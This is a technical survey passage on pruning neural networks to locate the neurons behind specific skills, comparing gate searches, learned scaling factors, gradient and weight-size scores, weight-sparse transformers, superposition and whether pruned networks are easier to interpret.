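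The starting factors determine whether a gradient search falls into this trap. If all the factors start at 1, K is inactive and neither E nor K affects the output, so the penalty lowers their factors with no opposing gradient. If E starts at 0.9 and F at 0.2, K receives 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and is active from the first step, so training can make use of it.

Using VGG-16 and 1,000 images, Khakzar and colleagues measured how many of the 10% of neurons that each method ranked highest had been inactive in the original network. The share was about 8% when the factors started at 1, as Wang, Su and colleagues recommend, and higher when they started at random values. It was about 69% for a greedy search that Khakzar and colleagues had designed never to remove an inactive neuron. This result proves that bad solutions exist, but it is little evidence of how ordinary greedy searches behave, because they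 would remove inactive neurons first.

Their remedy is to select neurons by how much they contribute to the original response. The simpler of their two measures is

contribution = |output of the neuron × slope of the response with respect to that output|

which needs a single pass through the network. The other averages the slope while raising the neuron's output from zero to its actual value in 50 steps. Both give an inactive neuron a score of zero. To check what each path encoded, the team generated an image that maximised the response using that path alone. For a photograph of figs, paths chosen by contribution produced recognisable figs at 98% sparsity. Paths from the pruning searches produced something like noise, except when the factors had started at 1.

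The remedy assumes that a silent neuron contributes nothing, which is true only if removing a neuron means setting it to zero. In the exclusive-or network, B already outputs zero on the input (0,1), so setting it to zero changes nothing there. Holding B at its average of 0.25 would lower the answer from 1 to 0.525, because the correct answer depends partly on B outputting zero. Khakzar and colleagues defend the use of zero, arguing that it represents the absence of a feature in a ReLU network. If removed neurons are set to another value, it is safer to keep the gate search, start the gates open, and check whether the core contains neurons that never fire on the task data in the intact network.

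### Skills that share neurons

All these searches aim to find a skill in a limited set of neurons. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tests whether this is possible on a task with two known skills. The input has 18 task bits in six groups of three, plus six control bits that select groups. The network must compute whether the selected groups contain an odd number of ones. One skill is doing this for the first three groups together, and the other is doing it for the last three. The training data also includes problems on each group alone, because the combined problems are very hard to learn without these simpler ones.

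Michaud and colleagues scored each neuron by how much its ablation changed the loss on the first skill, then removed neurons in order from the lowest score. Accuracy on that skill soon fell, but 1,000 more training steps on it restored accuracy at higher levels of pruning. That is too few steps to learn the skill from scratch, so the pruned network must have kept part of the mechanism. But even when they pruned as much as they could without losing the first skill, a little retraining often brought back some of the second. The random starting weights strongly affected how entangled the skills were, and in some networks the skills separated cleanly.

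They then trained the full network further on the first skill alone, with a group-sparsity penalty. For each neuron, this penalty takes the square root of the sum of its squared incoming and outgoing weights, then adds the results over all neurons. Unlike ordinary weight decay, it favours concentrating the computation in few neurons. Suppose two identical ReLU neurons each have an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 4. Each adds √(9 + 16) = 5 to the penalty, for a total of 10. One neuron with both weights multiplied by √2 has the same effect on the output as the pair, but adds only about 7.1.

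After 10,000 steps with this penalty, the network kept the first skill under heavier pruning, and retraining could not recover the second skill at any level of pruning. The penalty had moved the first skill into fewer neurons and shrunk the weights that served only the second, since nothing counteracted it there. This training is useful for building a specialised model or removing an unwanted ability. However, it created the separation between the skills, so the result doesn't show that they were separate beforehand.

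Results from a real language model were less encouraging. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B for Python code, using a fast estimate of each neuron's ablation score. After moderate retraining, removing the neurons with the lowest scores gave the same loss as removing neurons at random. They take this as a sign that the model has no distinct set of Python neurons, or at least none that they could find with these scores. However, retraining may have hidden an initial difference between the two pruned models, and they acknowledge that a better pruning method might separate skills better. Python is also a very broad task that probably draws on much of what the model has learned.

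### Training a model so that tasks separate

If skills are tangled in ordinary networks, another option is to train a network in which they are less likely to tangle. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI take this approach with weight-sparse transformers. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer and fewer weights over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many of them.

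Most of the models have eight layers and were trained on Python code that larger OpenAI models generated. Like other transformers, they pass information between blocks through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every block reads from and adds to. Each position in the list is a channel, and most of the models have 2,048 channels.

The search operates on nodes, which are smaller than the attention heads that Voita and colleagues pruned. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one point where a block reads from or writes to a single residual channel. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to another therefore forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

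Each of the 20 tasks is a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. Besides closing strings and recalling a variable's type, they include:

- closing a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply it is nested
- choosing a colon or "in" depending on whether a loop began with "while" or "for"
- opening a file for reading or writing, depending on its name

The target loss of 0.15 corresponds to giving the correct continuation a probability of about 86%.

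### The search for the smallest circuit

The search gives every node a step-function gate, which applies to all tokens and all examples alike, and mean-ablates the nodes whose gates are closed. It keeps each gate's trainable number between −1 and 1 and minimises

task loss + c × number of open gates

using a surrogate gradient for the step. The coefficient c starts at around 0.0001, so closing 100 gates is worth a rise of 0.01 in the loss. Each training batch contains 64 pairs of examples, where the two members of a pair have opposite answers.

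The result is sensitive to the settings, including c, the learning rate, the starting values and the smoothness of the surrogate, so an automatic tuner runs the search 256 times for each combination of model and task. Early runs are usually poor and later ones much better. Bisection then finds the number of nodes that just meets the target.

At every target loss, this procedure found much smaller circuits than ranking the nodes by a gradient-based estimate of their importance did. Gao and colleagues also tried the hard concrete gates that Cao and colleagues had used, but these didn't improve on the step function.

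Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the sparse model intact severely reduced performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed lowered its general loss and made its circuits smaller.

The sparse model's circuits have about 16 times fewer edges than those of a dense model with equal loss, but the gates remove nodes. Ten channels that feed ten neurons have 100 edges in a dense model and might have 15 in a sparse one, so part of the gap would appear even if both circuits had the same number of nodes. Edges are still the sensible measure for someone tracing the connections, but the sparse model doesn't necessarily use 16 times fewer neurons.

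### Closing a string with 12 nodes

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its main parts are two neurons in the first feed-forward block and one later attention head. One neuron detects quotes, and its output is positive on any opening quotation mark. The other classifies the mark, and its output is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote.

The attention head then carries this information to the end of the string. A head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, uses the softmax function to turn the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the tokens' "values" with these weights. Here the key comes from the detector and the value from the classifier. If the opening quote scores 5 and nine other tokens score 0, the quote gets about 94% of the weight. The average is therefore clearly positive or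 negative, and its sign selects the matching closing quote.

The query appears to be constant. Replacing it with a fixed value throughout the original training data raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero.

The two neurons and the head's two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. The circuit describes only what these parts do on this task, and the other 32 edges suggest that they may do other things elsewhere.

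The circuit for nested lists gave a stronger test because it predicted mistakes. One attention head averages an open-bracket signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head uses a high average to detect nesting. Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 over 20 tokens, but only 0.02 over 100. The model should therefore misclassify a long nested list as flat, and a flat list as nested if an earlier comment contains unmatched brackets. Both errors occurred, and the error on long lists also appeared in the unpruned model and in dense models of similar ability. A circuit that passed the ablation test by chance would probably not have predicted this.

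### What the small circuits cost

The published circuits were partly edited by hand. Gao and colleagues interpreted three of them, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about one researcher day on each. This work included removing leftover nodes and, in the nested-list circuit, merging redundant ones by rescaling. Their short description of that circuit uses six channels but leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. Node counts taken after such editing aren't comparable with the unedited output of another search.

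Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability, both in training and in use, because scattered zeros do little to speed up computation on current chips. Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models to match the efficiency of dense ones, so training them is not a practical way to build a leading model.

One preliminary way to apply the method to existing models is to train a sparse model alongside a frozen dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. In one test, changing the sparse model's quote-type signal from double to single and translating the change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit to the signal that distinguishes "while True" from "return True" had a weaker effect. These edits show that each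 signal has a counterpart in the dense model, but not that the dense model computes it in the same way.

Follow-up work has tested how far the benefit of sparsity extends. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies single weights instead of circuits and finds that many of the non-zero ones can be explained individually. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tests whether pruning an ordinary model after training gives the same advantage. It prunes vision transformers, which classify images, and searches for the circuit that serves each class. As a share of the remaining weights, the pruned models' circuits were no smaller than the dense model's, and at equal fidelity they were slightly larger. With 70% and 90% of the weights removed, the circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than in the dense model. Removing the same shares of weights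 at random from any circuit would shrink it slightly more, by about 3.3 and 10 times.

Pruning after training therefore may not separate tasks as training under a strict limit seems to, although the two studies also differ in their data and in how many weights they removed. Part of the increase may come from the test itself, since mean ablation damaged the pruned models more easily. When activations from other images replaced the means, the 70% model's circuits were still larger than the dense model's, but the 90% model's circuits were no longer measurably different in size.

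## Ranking neurons by learned factor and by weight size

One way to choose which neurons to remove is to rank them by the size of their weights, assuming that a neuron with small weights has little effect. This needs no data or training. Learning a factor for each neuron can take thousands of training steps, so it is only worth doing if the learned factors rank neurons better.

### The competing scores

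In the table below, hᵢ is the output of neuron i, vᵢ is its outgoing weight, sᵢ is its scaling factor, and L is the loss. E[ ] is the average over the dataset, and ‖ ‖ is a norm (the square root of a sum of squares).

| Score | Formula | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one weight | Absolute value of w | The stored weights |
| Norm of a neuron's weights | ‖w‖, over incoming weights, outgoing weights or both | The stored weights |
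| Spread of activation | √E[(hᵢ − E[hᵢ])²] | One pass through the data |
| Weight times activity | ‖vᵢ‖ · √E[hᵢ²] | One pass through the data |
| Loss after ablation | L at sᵢ = 0, minus L at sᵢ = 1 | One pass for every neuron |
| Gradient at the factor | −∂L/∂sᵢ at sᵢ = 1, or the average of its square | One pass forwards and one backwards |
| Learned factor | The sᵢ that minimises L + λ(s₁ + … + sₙ) | A training run |

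The first score rates a single connection, and the others rate a whole neuron. For language models, the ablation score is often the drop in the log-probability of the predicted word, which *NEAT* (2025) uses as one of its baselines. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), which prunes a small language model, uses weight times activity. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) explains why to multiply the two: activity alone doesn't show how much a neuron changes the next layer, and outgoing weights alone don't show whether the inputs of interest activate it.

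### What the learned factor measures

In a simple case the learned factor has an exact formula. Suppose the output is v₁h₁ + … + vₙhₙ plus a bias, the weights are frozen, and the target is the full network's own output. Changing the factors then produces the error

(s₁ − 1)v₁h₁ + … + (sₙ − 1)vₙhₙ

Take half the mean squared error as the loss. If the neurons' outputs average zero and are uncorrelated, the products of different neurons' terms average zero as well, which leaves

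L = ½ Σ vᵢ²E[hᵢ²](sᵢ − 1)²

Each neuron therefore has its own parabola, with a = v²E[h²], and soft thresholding sets its factor to 1 − λ/a, or to zero if a is at most λ. (In the exclusive-or network, a was twice v²E[h²] because the loss was not halved.) The learned factor depends on the neuron's outgoing weight and its activity, and incoming weights affect it only through h.

Here are five neurons with λ = 0.1. C always outputs 1, and D1 and D2 have identical outputs. All the other outputs average zero and are uncorrelated.

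| Neuron | v | E[h²] | a | Rise in loss if set to zero | Learned factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 0.975 |
| B | 4 | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.975 |
| D1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Shares a total of 1.9 with D2 |
| D2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Shares a total of 1.9 with D1 |

Ranking by weight size puts B first and A last, but removing A raises the loss a hundred times as much as removing B, because B's output is almost always zero. If A is a linear neuron, rescaling could also raise its outgoing weight to B's without changing a or the network's output.

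C's rank depends on whether the output bias is trainable. With a fixed bias, removing C shifts every answer by 2. A trainable bias can compensate for that shift, so a becomes v² times the variance of h. C has no variance, so its factor drops to zero. The spread of activation also gives C a score of zero, but it doesn't take outgoing weights into account, so a neuron whose activation varies widely would rank first even if its outgoing weight were zero.

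The plain gradient score is zero for every neuron here, because the full network already matches its target and the loss is therefore flat at s = 1. Squaring each example's gradient before averaging helps when the targets are real labels and some error remains. If r is the error on one example, the gradient for that example is rvh. When the size of the error is unrelated to the neuron's activity, the average squared gradient is E[r²] times a, so it ranks the neurons in the same order as a.

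For uncorrelated neurons, the learned factor gives the same ranking as the ablation loss, a/2, except that all neurons whose a is below λ tie at zero. If all neurons were uncorrelated, there would be little reason to train factors just to rank them.

### Neurons that do the same work

D1 and D2 overlap. Removing either one raises the loss by 0.5, but removing both raises it by 2, so adding their individual scores gives only half the actual increase. *OrthoReg* (2020) criticises earlier pruning methods for adding scores this way, because it assumes that filters are independent when those within a layer are highly correlated. *GLASS* (2025), a method for skipping neurons while a language model runs, treats its gradient score as a ranking heuristic because it removes many neurons at once, and their individual scores may not add up to the combined effect.

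Training both factors together accounts for the overlap. The loss depends only on their sum, and the best sum is 1.9. Since L1 doesn't favour any split, gradient descent from 1 and 1 ends at 0.95 each and keeps both neurons, although one neuron with a factor of 1.9 could replace them.

Joint training has a clearer advantage if the two outgoing weights are 1 and −1. The neurons then cancel each other out, but removing either one raises the loss by 0.5, so both look useful in a greedy search. When both factors are trained together, the loss is ½(s₁ − s₂)², so the penalty lowers them together without raising this loss, and both reach zero.

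Real models contain overlapping groups too. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". They switched off the other feed-forward neurons in the same six layers, except for four that are important on a large share of prompts, and then removed every combination of the six. The table gives the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

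| Neurons removed from the group | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest neuron and one particular partner | 0.65 |
| Those two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron preserves much of the behaviour by itself, with a divergence of 0.68, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. A ranking by single ablations would put all six neurons near the bottom. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

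### Mozer and Smolensky's relevance

Mozer and Smolensky had already questioned weight size in 1988. They gave four reasons why a unit with large outgoing weights may have little effect:

- The effects of its connections may cancel.
- The units it feeds may be near saturation, where even a large input barely changes their output.
- Those units may themselves have small outgoing weights.
- Its activity may be nearly constant, so that a bias could replace it, as with neuron C.

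What matters, they argued, is how much worse the network performs without the unit. To express this they gave every unit an attentional coefficient αᵢ, so that unit j computes

oⱼ = f(Σ wⱼᵢαᵢoᵢ)

where oᵢ is the activity of unit i, wⱼᵢ is the weight from i to j, and f is a squashing function such as the logistic. The relevance of unit i is then

ρᵢ = E(αᵢ = 0) − E(αᵢ = 1)

where E is the error on the training set. Measuring this for n units and p training patterns takes on the order of n × p presentations. They therefore estimate it from the slope at 1:

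estimated ρᵢ = −∂E/∂αᵢ at αᵢ = 1

This treats the error as changing linearly as the coefficient goes from 1 to 0. The coefficient is the same multiplier as the scaling factor in this procedure, but Mozer and Smolensky never train it. They considered adding a penalty to the error instead, but decided against it because the two terms are hard to balance and training often gets stuck in a compromise between them.

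The slope fluctuates during training, so they use a running average that gives the newest value a weight of 20%. They measure the slope on the absolute error, although they train the weights on the squared error. The slope of the squared error approaches zero as the output approaches its target, which was the problem in the five-neuron example. The absolute error has a kink at zero, so its slope doesn't vanish in this way. In that example, lowering one factor from 1 would raise the absolute error at the rate |v|E[|h|], which is also a product of weight and activity.

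In one of their tests, the choice of error measure changed which unit ranked first. The output had to be on when the first two of four inputs were on, or when all four were off. One hidden unit learned the rule and another the exception. With absolute error, the rule unit's relevance was 1.49 and the exception unit's was 0.17. With squared error, they were 0.029 and 0.033. The exception unit ranked higher there because networks learn the exception last and its remaining error is larger. Removing the exception unit leaves a simple rule that is right in 15 of 16 cases.

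### Cues and trains

In the cue-salience problem, the network had four inputs, one hidden unit and one output. The first input predicted the output perfectly, so the network needed no other input. The table gives averages over 100 runs with different starting weights.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the output | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Weight to the hidden unit | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
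| Estimated relevance | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The weights follow the correlations in the training data, while the relevance is close to zero for every input except the first. Measuring the error with each input removed gave the same result. The weights rank the right input first, but they also make the second and third inputs look useful, which matters when setting a threshold.

In the train problem, a network had to tell eastbound from westbound trains by seven features. Six of these were partly correlated with the direction, and the trained network used nearly all of them. Yet two features are enough, either a long car and a triangular load or an open car and white wheels. Mozer and Smolensky repeatedly removed the least relevant input and retrained until two were left. All 100 runs ended with one of the working pairs. Choosing two features at random would give a working pair 9.5%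 of the time (2 of 21 possible pairs), and other trimming procedures they tried succeeded in 50% to 90% of runs.

Two further experiments tested whether networks learn more reliably if they start large and are then trimmed. In the first, a network had to output one of four inputs, selected by two control inputs. Networks that started with four hidden units failed to learn this in 17% of runs, while those that started with eight and were trimmed to four never failed. In the second, which used random input-output pairs, trimming from six units to two cut the failure rate from 17% to 8.3%. These results favour starting with a wide network, but neither experiment compared relevance with another way of choosing which units to trim.

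### Large single weights

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied weight size in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, but they use "neuron" to mean an individual weight, or connection. Their results therefore apply to the first score in the table of formulas and only indirectly to whole neurons. They studied one small image classifier, LeNet-5, and two larger ones, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

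Chen and colleagues first set each weight to zero in turn and measured accuracy. On CIFAR-10, slightly more than 25% of the largest tenth of weights were also in the tenth whose removal reduced accuracy most. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10%, so weight size gives a little information about a weight's importance. But the measurement is weak. With 6,000 test images, accuracy can take only 6,001 values, so a network with far more weights than that must have many ties. They also acknowledge that the effect of one weight is close to noise in large networks, which would lower the overlap whatever the true relationship between size and importance.

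They then changed a tenth of the weights at once. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by the following number of percentage points:

| Change to the weights | Largest 10% | Next 10% | Smallest 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | 45.18 | 14.70 | 1.27 | 6.33 |
| Subtract a constant | 38.39 | 17.01 | 1.43 | 7.41 |
| Multiply | 74.38 | 5.10 | 1.80 | 5.08 |
| Divide | 79.33 | 3.89 | 1.51 | 3.33 |

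Multiplying and dividing necessarily change large weights most, so the first two rows are the fairer test. In both, the damage falls steadily through all ten groups, so weight size predicts sensitivity rather well. Differences between layers may confound this result, because the ranking covers the whole network and layers with few inputs usually have larger weights. The top group may therefore partly reflect which layers are sensitive.

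On Mini-ImageNet, changing the largest weights sometimes reduced accuracy less than changing small ones. Subtracting a constant from the largest weights of ResNet-18 lowered accuracy by 15.69 points, while subtracting it from any of three groups of small weights lowered accuracy by 21.37. Chen and colleagues don't pursue this result because it appeared only for particular datasets and operations.

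In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues set one group of weights to zero, kept it there and retrained the rest for 20 passes. On CIFAR-10, both ResNets stayed near chance accuracy after losing the largest tenth of their weights, but recovered after losing any other tenth. The groups were equal in size, so the number of missing weights can't explain the difference. When they divided the top tenth further, only removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1% caused lasting damage. Most large weights can therefore be replaced fairly easily, except for a few extremely large ones. The paper doesn't report how much the results varied between runs, so the exact position of the band is uncertain.

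### Predicting the damage from removing a neuron

Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) made the most direct comparison for whole neurons in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*. They removed channels from ImageNet classifiers one at a time, recorded the squared change in loss, and checked which scores that take little compute ranked the channels in the same order. To compute their own score, they placed a gate fixed at 1 after batch normalisation, took the gradient of the loss with respect to the gate on each batch, squared it, and averaged the results.

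The squaring is essential because the gradient in a fully trained network averages roughly zero over the data, so positive and negative values from different batches would otherwise cancel. Squaring also makes a channel count as important when removing it would lower the loss, since that removal changes the network too.

The table gives rank correlations with the measured damage, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The first number for each network is the average within layers, and the second covers all layers together.

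| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG-11 | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient at the gate | 0.87 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 0.93 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.65 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.81 | 0.74 / 0.30 |
| Batch-normalisation factor γ | 0.41 / 0.81 | 0.44 / 0.26 | 0.47 / 0.60 |

The gradient ranks neurons far better than the weights do throughout. These networks were trained without the penalty that gives γ its meaning in Network Slimming, so the last row is not a fair test of learned factors. The gate's position also matters. In the first convolution of ResNet-18's residual blocks, the gradient's correlation fell from 0.955 to 0.275 when the gate came before batch normalisation.

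In LeNet3, a small network, removing the channels and neurons with the smallest weights did as much harm as removing channels and neurons at random. The gradient score allowed nearly as many removals as measuring the effect of each ablation. Scores also go out of date as neurons are removed. In ResNet-18, scores that Molchanov and colleagues computed once at the start did much worse than scores they updated after each round.

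Comparing the final networks with those from learned factors is harder. The next table gives ImageNet errors before and after pruning, and the number of parameters left.

| Network | Learned factors | Gate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Ye and colleagues: 23.6% to 25.4%, 17.3 million | 22.6% to 24.6%, 17.8 million |
| ResNet-50 | Huang and Wang: 23.9% to 25.8%, 18.6 million | 23.8% to 24.5%, 17.9 million |

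Gate gradients give the lower final error in both rows, but the results don't show that either score chooses better neurons. In the first row, the gradient method started from a better network, and the error rose by about two points with both methods. In the second row, the error rose much less with gradients, but Molchanov and colleagues fine-tuned while pruning, whereas Huang and Wang did no fine-tuning after pruning.

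Using gradients to score neurons seems to help a great deal in language models, too. Shilov and colleagues compared eight scores by how useful the selected neurons were. For each score, they took the top five neurons in every layer on each prompt, then used an algorithm to group neurons that often appeared together. They counted a group as explaining a prompt if removing it from some set of layers clearly changed the prediction, but keeping it and removing almost all other feed-forward neurons in those layers did not.

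| Score | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activity times gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activity times norm of outgoing weights | 2.74% |
| Activity alone | 2.72% |
| Groups with their neurons shuffled | 2.91% |

Multiplying by the outgoing weights was enough in the five-neuron example, but it barely helps here. The neurons in that example fed the output directly. In a deep model, later layers may leave much of a neuron's output unused, yet the norm of its outgoing weights includes all of it. The comparison also depends on how well the grouping works, and each score was based on a single prompt, whereas pruning methods average over many.

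### Scores from activity patterns

Two newer scores use neither the size of the weights nor gradients. Wang (2026), in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks*, looks at how the activation function changes the similarities between neurons. For each layer, the method draws one graph that links neurons with similar inputs and another that links neurons with similar outputs. It then finds the patterns across neurons that differ most between the two graphs, by solving

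L_in x = μ L_out x

for the largest values of μ, where L_in and L_out are matrices that describe the graphs. These solutions give every neuron a position in space, and its score is the average squared distance to its neighbours in the first graph. A low score means that the layer hardly changes the neuron's relations to others.

In LeNet-5 on handwritten digits, removing small groups of high-scoring neurons lowered accuracy by 0.719 percentage points more than removing low-scoring ones. This difference is statistically clear but small, and Wang didn't run the same test with neurons ranked by weight size. The pruned networks were often more accurate than the originals, for example 94.09% against 93.34% with about half the parameters. But the original had trained for only one pass over the data and the pruned version got another, which may explain the gain. The score also doesn't depend on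 outgoing weights, so making one of those weights a thousand times larger wouldn't change it.

Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, score whole subsets of neurons. They reduce each neuron's output to its sign and count how often each pattern of signs occurs. Keeping only some neurons makes certain patterns indistinguishable. The mapping entropy measures what this loses, by spreading the probability of merged patterns evenly among them and comparing the result with the original:

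S = Σ p log(p / p̄)

where p is a pattern's true probability and p̄ its probability after the spreading. Suppose two neurons produce the patterns ++, +−, −+ and −− with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25. Keeping only the first neuron merges ++ with +−, so each gets 0.25, and S is about 0.096. Keeping only the second gives about 0.051, so the second is the better one to keep.

This method can handle duplicate neurons because it scores subsets. Mele and colleagues built a network of ten neurons, each an exact copy of one of two originals, and the best subset of two contained one copy of each. In a trained network, where the copies differed slightly, the best subset included both kinds only when it had four or more neurons. In a network of 30 neurons that distinguished the digit 1 from 7, the chosen subsets of 3 to 12 neurons were clearly more accurate than most random ones, but the advantage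 faded with larger subsets.

Mele and colleagues chose not to compare their method with ranking by weight size, because their method uses neither labels nor gradients. Their networks would also have been a poor test of ranking by outgoing weights, since the researchers fixed those weights and trained only the first layer. Neither new score has yet been shown to beat weight size, let alone a learned factor.

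### When weight size is enough

If all neurons in a layer have the same E[h²], a is proportional to v², so ranking neurons by the size of their outgoing weights gives the same order as ranking them by learned factor, except that neurons with a factor of zero are tied. Real networks can come fairly close to this. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Molchanov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between weight size and measured damage across all layers, compared with 0.92 for the gradient.

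When a neuron's output is bounded, a small outgoing weight is also more reliable evidence of unimportance than a large one is of importance. A logistic neuron outputs between 0 and 1, so with an outgoing weight of 0.01 it can change the receiving neuron's input sum by at most 0.01. A large weight doesn't guarantee importance, as neuron B shows. ReLU neurons have no upper limit on their output, so they can send a large signal even through a small weight.

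Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 feed-forward neurons in each of its 32 layers, so ablating each one separately on 1,000 prompts would take about 459 million runs of the model. Scoring neurons by the gradient at their factors takes 1,000 forward and backward runs, and scoring them by weight norm takes none. The weight norm may be good enough for a quick first round of pruning before retraining. The gradient is better for identifying the neurons a network relies on, and it still takes little computation. Training the factors jointly is most useful where neurons overlap or cancel each other out.

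## Whether the smaller network is easier to understand

Explaining a network requires describing what each neuron does and tracing how the neurons combine to produce the output. Removing neurons mainly leaves fewer of them to describe, while removing weights mainly leaves fewer connections to trace.

If two successive layers have 100 neurons each, there are 10,000 weights between them. Keeping ten neurons in each layer leaves 20 neurons to interpret and 100 connections. Each neuron in the second layer still has ten inputs, which can combine in 1,024 ways if each is either on or off. Removing 99% of the weights instead also leaves 100 connections, an average of one per neuron in the second layer. These connections are easy to trace, but there may still be 200 neurons to interpret.

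### Superposition

A short list of neurons only helps us understand a network if each neuron has a role that a person can describe. Many neurons don't seem to have one. In one small language model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across several of them. In this example, two neurons that can output negative numbers represent three concepts:

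| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 |
| Q | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| R | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect a concept, the next layer multiplies the two outputs by the numbers in that concept's row, adds the products and applies a ReLU. If only P is present, the sum is 1 for P and −0.5 for Q and R, and the ReLU turns the negative sums into 0. The network makes an error only when concepts occur together. If P and Q are both present, the output for each is 0.5 instead of 1.

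Suppose three concepts each occur independently in 1% of inputs. Two or more occur together in only about 3 inputs out of 10,000, so representing all three with two neurons instead of three reduces accuracy only slightly, and it lowers the penalty on the number of neurons. When the weights are trained along with the scaling factors, training therefore favors sharing neurons between concepts, and the smallest subnetwork may be harder to understand than a larger one.

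Freezing the weights prevents this repacking, but a reader can still misinterpret the core. Suppose the task only requires distinguishing P from the other two concepts. Neuron 1 can do this alone, so the search removes neuron 2. A reader might then call neuron 1 a detector for P, although the full network also uses it to represent Q and R.

Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition. If one neuron outputs P + Q and another outputs P − Q, each responds to both concepts, but there are as many neurons as concepts. Half the sum of their outputs is exactly P. A search for the neurons that represent P therefore has to keep both, and no scaling factors can remove Q from the network while keeping P.

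### Counting interpretable neurons

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) considered three hypotheses about how removing weights affects interpretability. It might make no difference until accuracy suffers, it might improve interpretability by clearing away parameters that obscure a simpler function, or it might reduce interpretability by forcing the network to compress its concepts.

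They measured interpretability with network dissection, which uses images that have a label for every pixel, covering colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each channel, the method marks the places where the channel's activity is in its own top 0.5%. It then divides the area shared by the marks and a concept's label by the total area the two cover together. A channel counts as interpretable if this ratio is above 0.05 for some concept. This threshold is low enough that a channel can pass with most of its marked area outside the concept. For example, if the marks cover 100 pixels, the label covers 300 and they share 20, the ratio is 20/380, or 0.053, although 80% of the marked area lies outside the concept.

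The networks were ResNet-50 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. In each round, Frankle and Bau removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained again. This left every neuron in place. They examined 2,048 channels in the last group of layers, in three networks with different starting weights.

| Weights left | Accuracy | Interpretable channels and concepts |
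|---|---|---|
| 100% down to 16.8% | Same as the unpruned network | About as many as before pruning |
| About 10% | One percentage point lower | Gradual decline |
| Below 10% | Falls more steeply | Further decline, with objects and scenes most likely to disappear |

The results support the hypothesis of no relationship. Removing up to 83% of the weights made the channels neither harder nor easier to label. Frankle and Bau put the limit at more than 90% in their summary, but in their detailed results the channels become harder to label once more than 83.2% of the weights are removed.

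The labels were less stable than the totals. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable channels were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. Only about 56% of the original labels therefore remained valid, so they can't be reused for a retrained network without checking.

Frankle and Bau didn't test the removal of whole channels. They suggest that it could reduce interpretability, because the network has less room for intermediate concepts, or could leave a higher percentage of interpretable channels. That percentage can rise without any channel becoming clearer. If 1,000 of 2,000 channels are interpretable and pruning removes 800 of the others, it rises from 50% to 83%.

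The amount of pruning may also matter. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports that moderate pruning can make the parts of an image that influence a classifier more closely match the parts people attend to, but excessive pruning harms the quality of the learned concepts.

### Tracing a whole computation

Network dissection evaluates neurons one at a time. An experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, instead tested whether a person could follow an entire network. The classifier had 784 input pixels, two hidden layers of 32 neurons each and ten outputs. It had 26,432 weights and was just over 95% accurate.

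The researchers first pruned every layer, using a similar cycle of removal and retraining. This left 539 weights, about 2%, and an accuracy of 90.5%. They then drew the computation as a graph of its values and operations, with 963 vertices and 1,173 edges, and found it difficult to extract any insight from the graph.

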